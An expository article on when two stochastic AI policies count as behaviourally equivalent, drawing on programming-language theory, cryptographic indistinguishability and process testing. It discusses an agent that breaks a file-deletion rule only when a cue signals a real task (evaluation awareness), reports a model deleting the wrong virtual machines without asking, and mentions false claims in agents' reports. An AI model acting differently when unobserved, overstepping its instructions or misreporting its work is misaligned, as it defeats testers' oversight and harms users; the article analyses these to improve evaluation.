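# Behavioural equivalence of stochastic AI policies relative to a specification

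## What it means for two AI policies to behave the same

An AI policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of inputs and actions. For a chatbot, an action is the next piece of text. For an AI agent, which works through tasks with tools such as a file browser or a command line, actions also include commands that change its environment. Most such policies are stochastic, meaning that the same request can lead to different actions at different times. Two policies are behaviourally equivalent when no permitted way of using and observing them reveals a difference between them.

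Equivalence matters when an engineer wants to replace one model with another, or when a tester wants to infer from a model's behaviour in tests how it will behave in use. Other fields studied equivalence earlier. Programming-language theorists call two programs contextually equivalent when swapping one for the other inside any larger program never changes the observable result, and cryptographers defend a cipher by showing that an attacker can hardly distinguish it from an ideal random one. Both kinds of equivalence depend on the observer and on what it can observe.

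### Contexts, observations and specifications

A context is everything around a policy that supplies its inputs and uses its outputs. It may be a person typing requests, a larger program, a company's deployment, or a test harness (software that feeds tasks to a model and collects the results). An observation is what someone records when a policy runs in a context. It can range from the full transcript of inputs and actions to a single "pass" or "fail".

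Runs that receive the same benchmark score can differ greatly in behaviour. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, re-examined 84 passes by five agent configurations on a benchmark of professional tasks. They checked whether the benchmark's own grader would award each pass again, whether the agent had computed its answer in a traceable way, whether its closing report made a false claim, and whether the result held up over five runs. Only 19 of the 84 passes cleared all four checks.

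A specification is a statement of acceptable behaviour. OpenAI (2025) publishes a long one in prose, the Model Spec, for its own models. It addresses mishaps such as an assistant deleting all the files on a desktop when asked to clean it up; one remedy is to ask a clarifying question first. A specification can be a property that every run must satisfy, such as "ask before deleting a file", or a reference policy whose behaviour counts as correct. A property reduces each transcript to a pass or a fail. Two agents that always ask before deleting a file, but word the question differently, never produce the same transcript, yet they behave the same relative to this property because both always pass.

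### Describing a system by its behaviour alone

To compare policies from the outside, we need a description of each that leaves out whatever an outside observer cannot access, such as memory, weights and code. For this purpose, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use what they call a transducer in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. A transducer consists of a probability distribution over the next output and a rule that takes the output that occurred and the input that followed, and returns a new transducer. The new transducer describes the system's behaviour from then on.

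Unrolled over time, a transducer amounts to a table that lists, for every finite sequence of inputs, the probability of every sequence of outputs. The table must satisfy a causality condition: outputs up to a given moment may not depend on inputs that arrive later. McGregor and colleagues prove that the step-by-step description and the table carry the same information. Very different machines can share a transducer. A model that keeps a running summary of a conversation and a model that rereads the whole conversation before each reply have the same one, provided that their output probabilities agree after every history. (The word needs some care. *From monoliths to modules*, a 2025 paper on models of environments, gives the name "transducer" to the machine with its hidden state, and "interface" to the behaviour.)

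Cryptographers have worked with essentially the same object for longer. Maurer (2002), in *Indistinguishability of Random Systems*, described a system by the conditional distribution of each output, where the i-th output is conditioned on the first i inputs and the previous i − 1 outputs. Two systems are equivalent if these distributions agree at every step. The definition is useful because replacing a component of any larger system with an equivalent one leaves the behaviour of the whole exactly the same.

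The rule assumes that an observer cannot rewind a policy and try a different input with the same random draws. *Coupling of Random Systems*, by Lanzenberger and Maurer, gives a small example of why this matters. A device accepts one query, either 0 or 1, and answers with a random bit. One version draws two independent bits in advance, one for each possible query. Another draws a single bit and returns it whatever the query. Since the device answers only once, an observer sees a fair coin flip from either version. If the observer could rewind the device, keeping its random draws, and enter the other query, the single-bit version would always repeat its answer, while the two-bit version would repeat it only half the time. A transducer does not capture this difference. Restarting a policy with new random draws is a weaker power, and it cannot distinguish policies that have the same transducer.

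A transducer also determines how a system *would* behave on any number of input sequences over any number of trials, as the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), states explicitly. A tester has only a finite number of runs, so the transducer contains more information than any tester has.

### Measuring a difference

Exact agreement is rare, so one needs a measure of disagreement. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. For distributions P and Q over a finite set of outcomes it equals

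d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. The event that attains the maximum is the set of outcomes that P makes more likely than Q does. The distance is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they have no outcome in common. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart.

The total variation distance between P and Q is also the largest distinguishing advantage a tester can achieve. Karpman (2023), in *A short introduction to provable security in symmetric cryptography*, defines this advantage for a tester who receives one sample and answers with one bit. It is the absolute difference between the probability of answering 1 when the sample comes from P and the probability of answering 1 when it comes from Q. A tester achieves the maximum by answering 1 on exactly the outcomes that are more likely under P than under Q. Maurer points out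 that if a fair coin decides which of two systems is inside a closed box, the best guesser is right with probability ½ + ½ × advantage, so an advantage of 0.1 means being right 55% of the time.

The tester of an interactive system also picks the inputs, and can base each one on earlier outputs. Lanzenberger and Maurer therefore take the largest total variation distance between the two systems' transcripts over all "environments", their word for contexts. They also prove that applying the same function to both observations never increases the distance, so recording less never helps a tester tell the systems apart.

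Let C be a class of contexts, O an observation and ε a tolerance between 0 and 1. Two policies are equivalent for C, O and ε if, in every context in C, the total variation distance between their distributions of O is at most ε. When C contains all contexts, O is the full transcript and ε is 0, two policies are equivalent exactly when they have the same transducer.

Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, gives a definition of this kind for AI policies. It compares policies over a set of "probes", interactions that put a policy into some internal state before it faces one fixed situation. Two policies are ε-behaviourally equivalent if, under every probe, the absolute differences between their action probabilities in that situation sum to at most ε. This sum is twice the total variation distance. The definition averages over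 the internal states that a probe can produce, so a policy that chooses between two actions by coin flip in every state is equivalent to one whose internal state determines the action, provided each action results half the time under every probe.

When the tolerance ε is positive, small differences can accumulate. Ten successive model updates, each within 0.01 of its predecessor, can leave the last model 0.1 away from the original. Equivalence up to ε is therefore not strictly an equivalence relation.

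### Two agents that break a rule equally often

In a hypothetical example, the specification is "ask before deleting a file", and every task gives the agent some occasion to delete one. Agent A breaks the rule with probability 0.001 on each task, independently of the others. Agent B always breaks it on tasks that contain a certain cue, such as a folder with a particular name, and never on other tasks. The cue occurs in 1 task in 1,000.

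The two agents have different transducers, since their responses to the cue differ. Suppose a tester draws a fresh random task for every run and records only pass or fail. Agent A fails each run with probability 0.001 because of its own randomness. Agent B fails with the same probability because that is the chance of drawing a task with the cue. The runs are independent, so every string of passes and fails has the same probability under A as under B. *Sublinear bounds on the distinguishing advantage for multiple samples* (2020) states that a tester's advantage in distinguishing two distributions from n independent samples is at most n times the advantage from one. Here the advantage from one sample is zero, so even a million runs would not help the tester distinguish the agents. They would only give a precise estimate of the failure rate both agents share, 1 in 1,000.

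Small changes to the context or the observation alter the verdict:

| Context | Observation | Event | Agent A | Agent B | Total variation distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run on a random task | Pass or fail | Fail | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Two runs on the same random task | Both results | Both fail | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001998 |
| One run on a random task | Result, and whether the task has the cue | Cue and fail | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001998 |
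| One run on a task chosen for its cue | Pass or fail | Fail | 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 |
| One run on a task without the cue | Pass or fail | Fail | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

Running each task twice distinguishes the two agents because the cue that makes agent B fail is still there the second time. If agent B fails one run, it is certain to fail the other, whereas agent A fails both only by coincidence, with probability 0.001 × 0.001.

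*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives a general account in which each task has its own success probability and a benchmark is a sample of tasks from a wider population. With one run per task, the results depend only on the mean of those probabilities. With two runs per task, they also depend on the mean of the squared probabilities, which equals the square of the mean plus the variance across tasks. The same holds for failure probabilities. Agent A's failure probability is the same on every task, while agent B's has a variance of 0.000999, which equals the difference between 0.001 and 0.000001 in the table.

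Recording whether the task contained the cue is as useful as a second run and takes less work. However, the tester must know which feature of the task to record, which isn't necessary when repeating the run.

Equivalence also depends on the tolerance ε. With ε = 0.01, the agents count as equivalent in every row of the table except the one where the tester picks a task based on its cue. The same tolerance is harder to meet in longer contexts. In a context made up of 1,000 random tasks, each run twice, Agent B never produces a mixed pair (one pass and one fail on the same task), while Agent A produces at least one with probability 0.86. A tester who looks for mixed pairs therefore has an advantage of at least 0.86. If a difference shows up in a repeatable context, the tester's advantage grows towards 1 with enough repetition, so a tolerance means little without a limit on context length.

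Standard agent benchmarks have the blind spot shown in the first row. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) adds that published work often reports a success rate from a single run, which leaves no repeats to compare.

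Results from repeated runs also need careful interpretation. Rabanser and colleagues propose a measure called outcome consistency, which gives a task with success rate p the score (2p − 1)² and averages over tasks. Agent B, which does the same thing every time on any given task, would score 1, and Agent A would score 0.996. A task that always fails scores as highly as one that always succeeds, so Agent B's higher score does not help a user whose folder has the wrong name.

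### Replacing a model and trusting a test

The smallest kind of replacement keeps the model and changes only the hardware it runs on. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the company serves its model Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google under "strict equivalence standards". The stated aim is for users to get responses of the same quality on each. Equivalence here has to be judged by quality, a much coarser observation than wording, because tiny numerical differences between chips can change a word without making the answer worse.

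An upgrade to a new model is supposed to change behaviour, so a comparison of the two models should check whether the differences involve behaviour the specification covers. For example, *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post about file deletions by OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, quotes the company's finding that Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user intended. In one internal test before launch, Sol deleted virtual machines 5, 6 and 7 instead of 1, 2 and 3, without asking. A customer whose software relied on GPT-5.5 staying closer to what users intended would have had grounds to treat the two as different policies, even if Sol was better at the work.

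A policy's average success rate can rise even as its success rate on some tasks falls. Milletarì and Kundu compared a version of the open model Qwen before and after further training on business tasks. On 104 banking-support tasks, the mean success rate rose from 0.479 to 0.624. The observed rate rose on 69 of the tasks and fell on 28. Chance accounts for some of the falls, but the higher mean is no evidence that the new version does at least as well on each task. An approximate form of Maurer's substitution rule would give a firmer guarantee. If a larger system calls a component at most k times, replacing that component changes the whole system's behaviour by no more than the best advantage a tester could gain in telling the two versions apart with k queries. A benchmark average does not establish this bound, because it covers only one way of choosing the queries and the bound covers them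 all.

Inferring from tests how a policy will behave in use is also a question of equivalence, between that policy and an ideal one that follows the specification everywhere. For agent B, the ideal is an agent that always asks before deleting and is otherwise identical to B. On tasks without the cue, the two behave identically, down to the full transcript. If none of the test tasks contains the cue, agent B passes them all, and agent A looks like the worse choice because of its occasional random lapses. On a user's task that does contain the cue, agent B and the ideal agent are at distance 1.

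The cue could be any sign that a task is real and not a test, not just a folder name. Dependence on signs of testing is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI acknowledged the gap between tests and use in a September 2026 revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a new flagship model. It warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and directed readers to the findings on evaluation awareness alongside the test results.

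## Theory: programs that no surrounding program can tell apart

Agent B asks before every deletion unless its cue is present, so tests that omit the cue can't distinguish it from an ideal agent. Programming-language theorists avoid this kind of gap by comparing programs in every context their language can express. James Morris introduced the resulting relation, contextual equivalence, in his 1968 doctoral thesis, *Lambda-Calculus Models of Programming Languages*. In *LCF Considered as a Programming Language* (1977), Gordon Plotkin studied it for PCF, a small language that became the standard test case.

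### Equivalence in every context

Most of the theory concerns the λ-calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions. The term λx.M is the function that takes an input x and returns M, and MN applies the function M to N. A context C[·] is a program with a hole in it, and C[M] is the result of putting M in the hole. Since functions can take other functions as inputs, a context can pass M either data or another program, or pass M itself to another program.

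The only observation is whether the whole program stops or runs for ever ("diverges"). The context can convert other differences into a difference in whether the program stops. If M returns 3 and N returns 4, some context stops when the result is 3 and loops otherwise.

The contextual preorder is the one-sided version of contextual equivalence. M is below N, written M ≤ N, if C[N] stops for every context C such that C[M] stops. Replacing M with N then never makes a larger program hang. M and N are equivalent when M ≤ N and N ≤ M.

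Randomised programs can also contain M ⊕ N, which behaves as M or as N with probability ½ each. C[M] now stops with some probability, so *On Coinductive Equivalences for Higher-Order Probabilistic Functional Programs* (Dal Lago, Sangiorgi and Alberti, 2013) compares these probabilities. M ≤ N means that C[N] is at least as likely to stop as C[M] in every context C. M and N are equivalent if the two probabilities are equal in every context.

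Secrecy can be a case of this equivalence. In *On Probabilistic Applicative Bisimulation and Call-by-Value λ-Calculi*, Crubillé and Dal Lago (2014) write a one-bit cipher as a program that draws a random key bit, flips the message if the key is "true", and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Two programs each accept two messages, and one encrypts the first message while the other encrypts the second. Both output a fair random bit whatever the messages are, so no context can tell the programs apart, and an eavesdropper learns nothing about which message was encrypted.

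Now suppose each program uses the same cipher as before but also returns a function that encrypts further messages under the same key. A context can submit the messages "true" and "false", then use this function to encrypt the ciphertext it receives. Encrypting twice with one key restores the original message, so the context obtains "true" from one program and "false" from the other with probability 1.

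### Composition

If M and N are equivalent, then D[M] and D[N] are also equivalent for any system D that an engineer builds around them. To see why, take any outer context C. The combination C[D[·]] is itself a program with a hole, so by the definition of equivalence, C[D[M]] and C[D[N]] are equally likely to stop. Dal Lago and colleagues prove this for each construct of their language. They also prove that the contextual preorder is the largest relation that is preserved under composition and never ranks a program below one that is less likely to stop.

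The argument requires a class of contexts that is closed under nesting, meaning that wrapping one context in another produces a context that is also in the class. The class of all programs has this property, but a benchmark does not. If a company adds a second model that rewrites users' requests before they reach the first, the combination is a context that the benchmark did not contain. Equal behaviour on the benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee equal behaviour in the product.

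Equivalence is also hard to prove because it must hold in every context. A single context that distinguishes two programs refutes it, but a proof must cover infinitely many, including contexts that apply the program to itself. No algorithm can decide equivalence in general. Ralph Loader proved in *Finitary PCF Is Not Decidable* (2001) that none exists even for a fragment of PCF without recursion whose only data are truth values.

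### Matching programs step by step

Applicative bisimulation lets us prove programs equivalent without reasoning about contexts. Samson Abramsky devised it for deterministic functional programs, and Dal Lago and colleagues extended it to randomised ones. The method treats a program as a system with two kinds of move. Evaluating a program produces each possible function with some probability, and any remaining probability is the probability that evaluation diverges. Applying a function to an argument produces a new program.

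An applicative bisimulation is an equivalence relation R on programs that meets two conditions whenever it relates M and N:

1. For every equivalence class of R, M and N have the same probability of evaluating to a function in that class.
2. If M and N are already functions, then for every argument L, R relates the result of applying M to L and the result of applying N to L.

Two programs are bisimilar if some such relation contains the pair. To prove that they are, one writes down a relation containing the pair and checks the two conditions.

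For example, suppose one program diverges with probability ½, returns the function λx.x with probability ¼, and returns λx.(x ⊕ x) with probability ¼. Another diverges with probability ½ and otherwise returns λx.Ix, where I is the identity function λx.x. The three functions are written differently, but each returns something that behaves like its input, since choosing at random between x and x changes nothing. A relation can therefore put all three in one class, which both programs reach with probability ½, so the programs are bisimilar.

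This conclusion extends to all contexts only if composition preserves bisimilarity. Dal Lago and colleagues prove that it does using Howe's method. They enlarge the relation so that composition preserves it by construction, then show that the enlarged relation is still a bisimulation. Bisimilarity already contains every bisimulation, so the enlarged relation is the same as bisimilarity. Two bisimilar programs therefore remain bisimilar in any context, and since bisimilar programs stop with equal probability, they are contextually equivalent.

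Whether the converse holds depends on how the language handles arguments. Consider two programs built from L and P, which behave differently:

- F = λx.(L ⊕ P) flips a coin every time someone calls it.
- G = (λx.L) ⊕ (λx.P) flips a coin once and becomes one of two fixed functions.

F and G are not bisimilar. Evaluating F always gives a function whose next answer is still open, and evaluating G never does.

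In a call-by-name language, a function receives its argument unevaluated and evaluates it afresh at each use. A context that uses G twice therefore flips G's coin twice and can never test the same outcome a second time. Dal Lago and colleagues show that F and G are contextually equivalent in this setting, so bisimilarity is strictly finer than contextual equivalence. The two relations coincide for programs that make no random choices of their own, as long as the contexts can still flip coins.

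In a call-by-value language, evaluation comes first and the function receives the result. A context can then evaluate G, keep the function that comes out, and call it twice. If L diverges and P stops, both calls stop with probability ½ for G but only ¼ for F. For a typed language of this kind, Crubillé and Dal Lago prove that bisimilarity and contextual equivalence coincide. Their proof starts from a known result that a small family of tests characterises bisimilarity. A test in this family makes a move and continues, or copies the current state and succeeds if both copies pass. Every such test corresponds to a call-by-value context, so whenever two programs are not bisimilar, some context separates them. Call-by-name contexts lack the means to copy a program after evaluating it. (The same distinction applies to an AI agent with hidden memory: restarting it from the first prompt draws that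 memory anew, while replay from a saved state keeps it.)

The match between bisimilarity and contextual equivalence does not extend to their one-sided versions. The one-sided version of bisimulation is simulation, which requires the second program to be at least as likely as the first to reach each set of matching states. In call-by-value languages, simulation implies the contextual preorder, but the reverse fails. With the same L and P, G is at least as likely as F to stop in every context, yet neither simulates the other. Crubillé and Dal Lago trace the failure to tests that succeed if *either* of two copies stops. F passes such a test with probability ¾ and G with only ½, which reverses their order. A sequential program cannot carry out this test, because it never reaches the second copy if the first diverges. Someone replacing a component often needs only the one-sided guarantee, so a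 search for a simulation can fail even though the replacement is sound.

All these results concern discrete choices, such as a language model choosing each piece of text from a finite vocabulary. A policy that sets the force of a robot arm might instead draw a real number. *On Feller Continuity and Full Abstraction* (Barthe, Crubillé and colleagues, 2022) studies a call-by-value language with such draws. Bisimilarity and contextual equivalence coincide again if programs handle real numbers only through continuous functions. Without that restriction, several standard proof methods become unsound, which is worse than being too strict because they can classify two programs as equivalent when some context separates them.

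### The distance between two programs

Exact equivalence treats a difference of one in a billion like a difference of one half. Crubillé and Dal Lago (2015), in *Metric Reasoning About λ-Terms*, replace it with the context distance

δ(M, N) = sup |Pr(C[M] stops) − Pr(C[N] stops)|,

where the supremum runs over all contexts C. The supremum is the smallest number that no context exceeds. With "stops or not" as the observation, the expression inside it is the total variation distance between the two results.

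The distance δ(M, N) is 0 exactly when M and N are contextually equivalent. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so δ(M, N) ≤ δ(M, L) + δ(L, N) for any program L. Putting both programs in the same context D never increases the distance, so δ(D[M], D[N]) ≤ δ(M, N). As with equivalence, this holds because any context C around D[M] and D[N] gives a context C[D[·]] around M and N.

Crubillé and Dal Lago work out an example with two programs: the identity I, which stops at once, and Ω, which always diverges. The program I ⊕ Ω acts as I with probability ½ and diverges with probability ½. When run on their own, I and I ⊕ Ω stop with probabilities 1 and ½, so the distance between them is at least ½.

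To show that the distance is no larger, the paper first restricts attention to an "affine" language, in which a program uses each of its inputs at most once. It proves that a context in this language can do no better than feed the program a fixed sequence of arguments. If I stops with probability p on such a sequence, I ⊕ Ω stops with probability p/2, so the difference is p/2, which is at most ½. The distance in the affine language is therefore exactly ½.

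A companion paper of the same title, by Crubillé and Dal Lago (2017), lets contexts copy the program. The context C_n runs n copies in turn and stops only if they all do. It always stops when given I, but stops with probability 2^(−n) when given I ⊕ Ω, because each copy flips its own coin. The difference between these probabilities is 1 − 2^(−n), which is ¾ for two copies and above 0.999 for ten. It approaches 1 as n grows, so the distance between the copyable versions of I and I ⊕ Ω is 1.

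### A bound for n independent uses

Copying a program amplifies a difference at most in proportion to the number of copies. Let ε be the largest difference that any context can produce between M and N by using the program once, and let C be a context that uses at most n copies, each with fresh random draws and no shared memory. Then C produces a difference of at most nε.

To prove it, number the copies in the order in which C uses them. Let p_i be the probability that C stops when the first i copies are N and the rest are M. Then p_0 is the probability with M everywhere, and p_n is the probability with N everywhere. The programs behind p_(i−1) and p_i differ only in copy i. Everything around that copy, including all the other copies, forms a context that uses the program once, so |p_(i−1) − p_i| ≤ ε. Adding up the n steps gives

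|p_0 − p_n| ≤ |p_0 − p_1| + |p_1 − p_2| + … + |p_(n−1) − p_n| ≤ nε.

The proof holds even if C chooses its input to each copy after it has the results from earlier ones. Cryptographers call this kind of proof a hybrid argument, after the mixed intermediate programs. It makes the substitution rule for components easier to apply, since bounding the advantage from a single use is enough.

The bound is nearly exact for small differences. For I and a program that diverges with probability 0.001, C_100 runs 100 copies and gives a difference of 1 − 0.999^100, or about 0.095, while the bound is 0.1. For 1,000 copies, the difference is about 0.63 and the bound is 1, which excludes nothing.

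Two conditions limit how useful the bound is to an engineer. First, the uses must be independent. In the cipher example, the difference is 0 for one use of a key but 1 for two uses of the same key, where the bound would give 0. An agent that keeps notes between tasks shares state in the same way. Second, ε is the worst case over all single uses, not the average. Agents A and B fail equally often on a random task, but their failure rates differ by 0.999 on a task with the cue. For two or more tasks, the bound therefore exceeds 1, the largest possible difference, and is useless.

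### When copying makes every difference maximal

For some pairs of programs, using more copies makes the difference smaller. The table compares two pairs under the context C_n, which stops only if all n copies stop. Both pairs differ by ½ in a single use.

| Copies | I against I ⊕ Ω | Ω against I ⊕ Ω | Upper bound nε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
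| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 5 |

Crubillé and Dal Lago prove that no context in their sequential language separates the second pair, Ω and I ⊕ Ω, by more than ½, so their distance is exactly ½. A sequential context cannot continue once a copy of the program diverges. With Ω in the hole, the context stops only on runs where it never uses the program. With I ⊕ Ω in the hole, it can also stop on runs where it does use the program, but the first use diverges half the time. Using the program therefore raises the probability of stopping by at most ½, however many copies the context has.

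Other pairs fall in between. If one program stops with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, the probabilities that n copies all stop differ by 0.9^n − 0.8^n. This difference rises from 0.1 for one copy to about 0.27 for six and then falls, so the context distance is at least about 0.27. Crubillé and Dal Lago warn that finding the exact distance is hard even for programs this simple, since another context might produce a larger difference.

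They then identify two settings where copying does make every difference maximal, so any two copyable programs are at distance 0 or 1.

In one setting, every program terminates and the observation is whether it returns "true" or "false". If M returns "true" with probability α and N with a different probability β, a context can tell them apart by running n copies of the program it is given and counting the "true" answers. After k "true" answers, the context itself answers "true" with probability f(k/n), where f is a continuous function with f(α) = 0 and f(β) = 1. As n grows, its overall probability of answering "true" approaches 0 for M and 1 for N, even if α and β are as close as 0.500 and 0.501.

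In the other case, programs may diverge, but contexts can run copies side by side and continue as soon as one stops, a construct called parallel disjunction. This separates Ω from I ⊕ Ω, because the chance that at least one of n copies stops is 0 for Ω and 1 − 2^(−n) for I ⊕ Ω.

For programs that stop with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, Crubillé and Dal Lago combine "at least one" with "all". The context arranges copies in r groups of n, and it stops only if every group contains at least one copy that stops. For a program that stops with probability x, this happens with probability

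(1 − (1 − x)^n)^r.

The threshold t can be any value between the two programs' stopping probabilities, and r is (1/(1 − t))^n, rounded up. As n grows, the expression tends to 1 if x is above t and to 0 if x is below it. With t = 0.5 and n = 20, there are about a million groups. A program that stops with probability 0.6 then passes about 99% of the time, and one that stops with probability 0.4 practically never passes.

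Sequential contexts lacked the kind of test needed to tell F and G apart, and parallel disjunction adds it. Crubillé and Dal Lago note that adding parallel disjunction to a λ-calculus can also make simulation agree with the contextual preorder.

Test harnesses for AI models usually have a time limit, so the exception for Ω and I ⊕ Ω mostly doesn't apply to them. The harness cuts off a run that takes too long, records a fail and starts the next copy. Every run therefore gives a result, as in the setting where every program terminates, and a nonzero tolerance still needs a limit on the number of copies.

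### Contexts that read source code

The contexts considered so far could run a program but not inspect its text. Some versions of the programming language Lisp had functions called fexprs, which receive an argument as unevaluated source code. In *The Theory of Fexprs Is Trivial*, Mitchell Wand (1998) added a facility of this kind to the λ-calculus and showed that two programs were then contextually equivalent only if their texts were identical up to the names of their internal variables, as with λx.x and λy.y.

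The proof uses a context that takes the code in its hole, compares it with the code of M, stops if they match and loops otherwise. If M and N differ in more than variable names, this context separates them even if they compute the same function. For instance, x + x and 2 × x are no longer equivalent. A compiler that replaces one with the other to save time will change the result of some larger program, so no such optimisation is safe in every context.

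A neural network's weights correspond to a program's source code. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with the weights attached to them, changes the file but not the function the network computes, apart from rounding. No black-box context can distinguish the two networks, but a white-box context can distinguish them by comparing their files. If the class contains every white-box context, equivalence means identical weights. A less trivial notion of equivalence requires limiting what a white-box context can compute, which is a subject for complexity theory.

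In some settings, the context is meant to read the program's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyses games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. One of these games is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the ordinary one-shot game, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

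Now suppose each player submits the program "if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". The texts match, so both players cooperate and get 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as that player could secure against hostile opponents.

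The cooperation depends on the programs' text rather than their behaviour. If one player adds a comment, the program's instructions stay the same, but the texts no longer match and both players defect. Even renaming a variable has this effect, although Wand's equivalence ignores such changes. Other agents that can read their code may therefore treat two AI agents differently even if no user could tell the two apart.

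## Theory: what an interactive tester can observe

An AI agent usually exchanges messages with a user or other software while both keep running, whereas a context in the λ-calculus calls a program and waits for its result. Each side of the exchange can also make choices that the other does not see. Process theory is the study of such interacting systems. Each running party is called a process, so a policy in use is one process and its context is another.

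### Tests that run beside a process

*Testing Equivalences for Processes* (De Nicola and Hennessy, 1984) defines a test as a process that runs beside the one under test and can signal success with a special action, ω. The two processes move together when they perform matching actions, and either can also take internal steps alone. A run succeeds if it reaches a state where the test can perform ω. It fails if the processes get stuck or run forever without reaching such a state.

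The description of a process often leaves choices open, listing the possible next moves without giving their probabilities. One test can then have several possible runs. A process *may* pass a test if at least one run succeeds, and it *must* pass if every run succeeds. Each notion gives an observational preorder:

- P is below Q in the may preorder if Q may pass every test that P may pass.
- P is below Q in the must preorder if Q must pass every test that P must pass.

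A small example separates the two. Write a.V for a process that performs a and then behaves as V. The symbol □ marks a choice that the other party makes, and ⊓ marks a choice that the process makes internally and invisibly. Let

V = a.(b □ c) and W = a.(b ⊓ c).

Suppose a means opening a draft email, b means "send" and c means "delete". Once the draft is open, V carries out whichever command the user gives, but W has already selected one of the two and does not respond to the other.

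The test a.b.ω opens the draft, gives the command "send" and signals success if the process obeys. V must pass it. W may pass, but it fails if it has settled on "delete". Without probabilities, the may preorder compares only the sequences of actions that a process can complete. V and W can both complete "open, send" and "open, delete", so the may preorder cannot separate them. The must preorder does separate them, because W is below V but V is not below W.

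Both preorders can express conformance. If a specification is below an implementation in the must preorder, the implementation keeps every guarantee that the specification gives. If the implementation is below the specification in the may preorder, and tests signal "success" when a mishap occurs, the implementation can cause a mishap only where the specification allows one.

### Open choices and coin flips

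A specification may leave a choice open, and a stochastic policy often makes that choice at random. To compare the two, we need tests that handle both open and random choices. In *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes*, Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues (2008) consider every way of resolving the open choices in the test and the process. Each resolution leaves only random choices, so the test succeeds with a definite probability. Applying a test to a process therefore gives a set of success probabilities, one for each resolution.

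P is below Q in the probabilistic may preorder if, for every test, each probability in P's set is at most some probability in Q's set. P is below Q in the must preorder if, for every test, each probability in Q's set is at least some probability in P's set. For finite processes, which have no loops, comparing the highest probabilities is enough for the may preorder, and comparing the lowest is enough for the must preorder.

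Suppose a specification permits a greeting in English (a) or French (b), written a ⊓ b, and a policy chooses between them by flipping a fair coin, written a ⊕ b. The test a.ω succeeds if the greeting is in English. The set of success probabilities is {0, 1} for the specification and {½} for the policy. Under any test, each of the policy's success probabilities is an average of two that the specification allows, so its lowest is never below the specification's lowest and its highest is never above the specification's highest. The policy therefore conforms in both senses.

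For finite processes, the must preorder is stricter than the may preorder. Deng and colleagues report that if P is below Q in the must preorder, then Q is below P in the may preorder. This is because every test has a mirror test, whose lowest success probability is 1 minus the original's highest. Bernardo, Sangiorgi and Vignudelli (2014), in *On the Discriminating Power of Testing Equivalences for Reactive Probabilistic Systems*, describe building the mirror test by turning each success state into a dead end and giving every other state an extra internal step that leads to success.

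A proof that one process is below another still seems to require checking infinitely many tests. Deng and colleagues replace the tests with two kinds of step-by-step matching:

- In a *simulation*, whenever a state of P can perform an action, the matching distribution over states of Q can perform it too, with internal steps before or after if needed. The results must match again, in the right proportions.
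- A *failure simulation* also matches refusals. If a state can take no internal step and refuses every action in some set, the distribution matched with it must be able to reach, by internal steps, states that all refuse that set.

They prove that P is below Q in the may preorder exactly when Q can simulate P in this sense. P is below Q in the must preorder exactly when P can match every move and refusal of Q by a failure simulation. This solved a problem that Wang Yi and Kim Larsen had posed in 1992. The theorem covers only finite processes. A chatbot session with a limited length and a finite vocabulary is in principle a finite process, but it has far too many states for anyone to write out a simulation.

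### Two processes with identical statistics

Deng and colleagues give an example of two processes that behave identically in every single run and still fail each other's tests:

P = a.((b.d □ c.e) ⊕ (b.f □ c.g))

Q = a.((b.d □ c.g) ⊕ (b.f □ c.e))

For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to think of a country (a). The assistant flips a fair coin and does not reveal the result. The user can then ask one question, either "What language do people speak there?" (b) or "What is the currency?" (c). The replies d and f are "French" and "Japanese", and the replies e and g are "euro" and "yen".

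| Hidden coin | P on language | P on currency | Q on language | Q on currency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | French | euro | French | yen |
| Tails | Japanese | yen | Japanese | euro |

P has picked France or Japan and answers accordingly, while Q's two answers never fit the same country. If a user can ask only one question, both assistants answer "French" or "Japanese" to one of the questions, and "euro" or "yen" to the other, with probability ½ each. P and Q therefore have the same transducer, and no number of fresh one-question conversations can distinguish them.

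The test that Deng and colleagues use is

T = a.((b.d.ω ⊕ c.e.ω) ⊓ (b.f.ω ⊕ c.g.ω)).

After the opening request, T contains an open choice, in effect a bet on France or Japan. A fair coin then selects the question, and the test succeeds if the reply fits the bet.

Take P first. If the hidden country is France, a bet on France succeeds whichever question the coin selects, and a bet on Japan always fails. If it is Japan, the reverse holds. A resolution can place a different bet in each hidden state, so there are four to consider:

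| Bet if heads | Bet if tails | Success on P | Success on Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | Japan | 1 | ½ |
| France | France | ½ | ½ |
| Japan | Japan | ½ | ½ |
| Japan | France | 0 | ½ |

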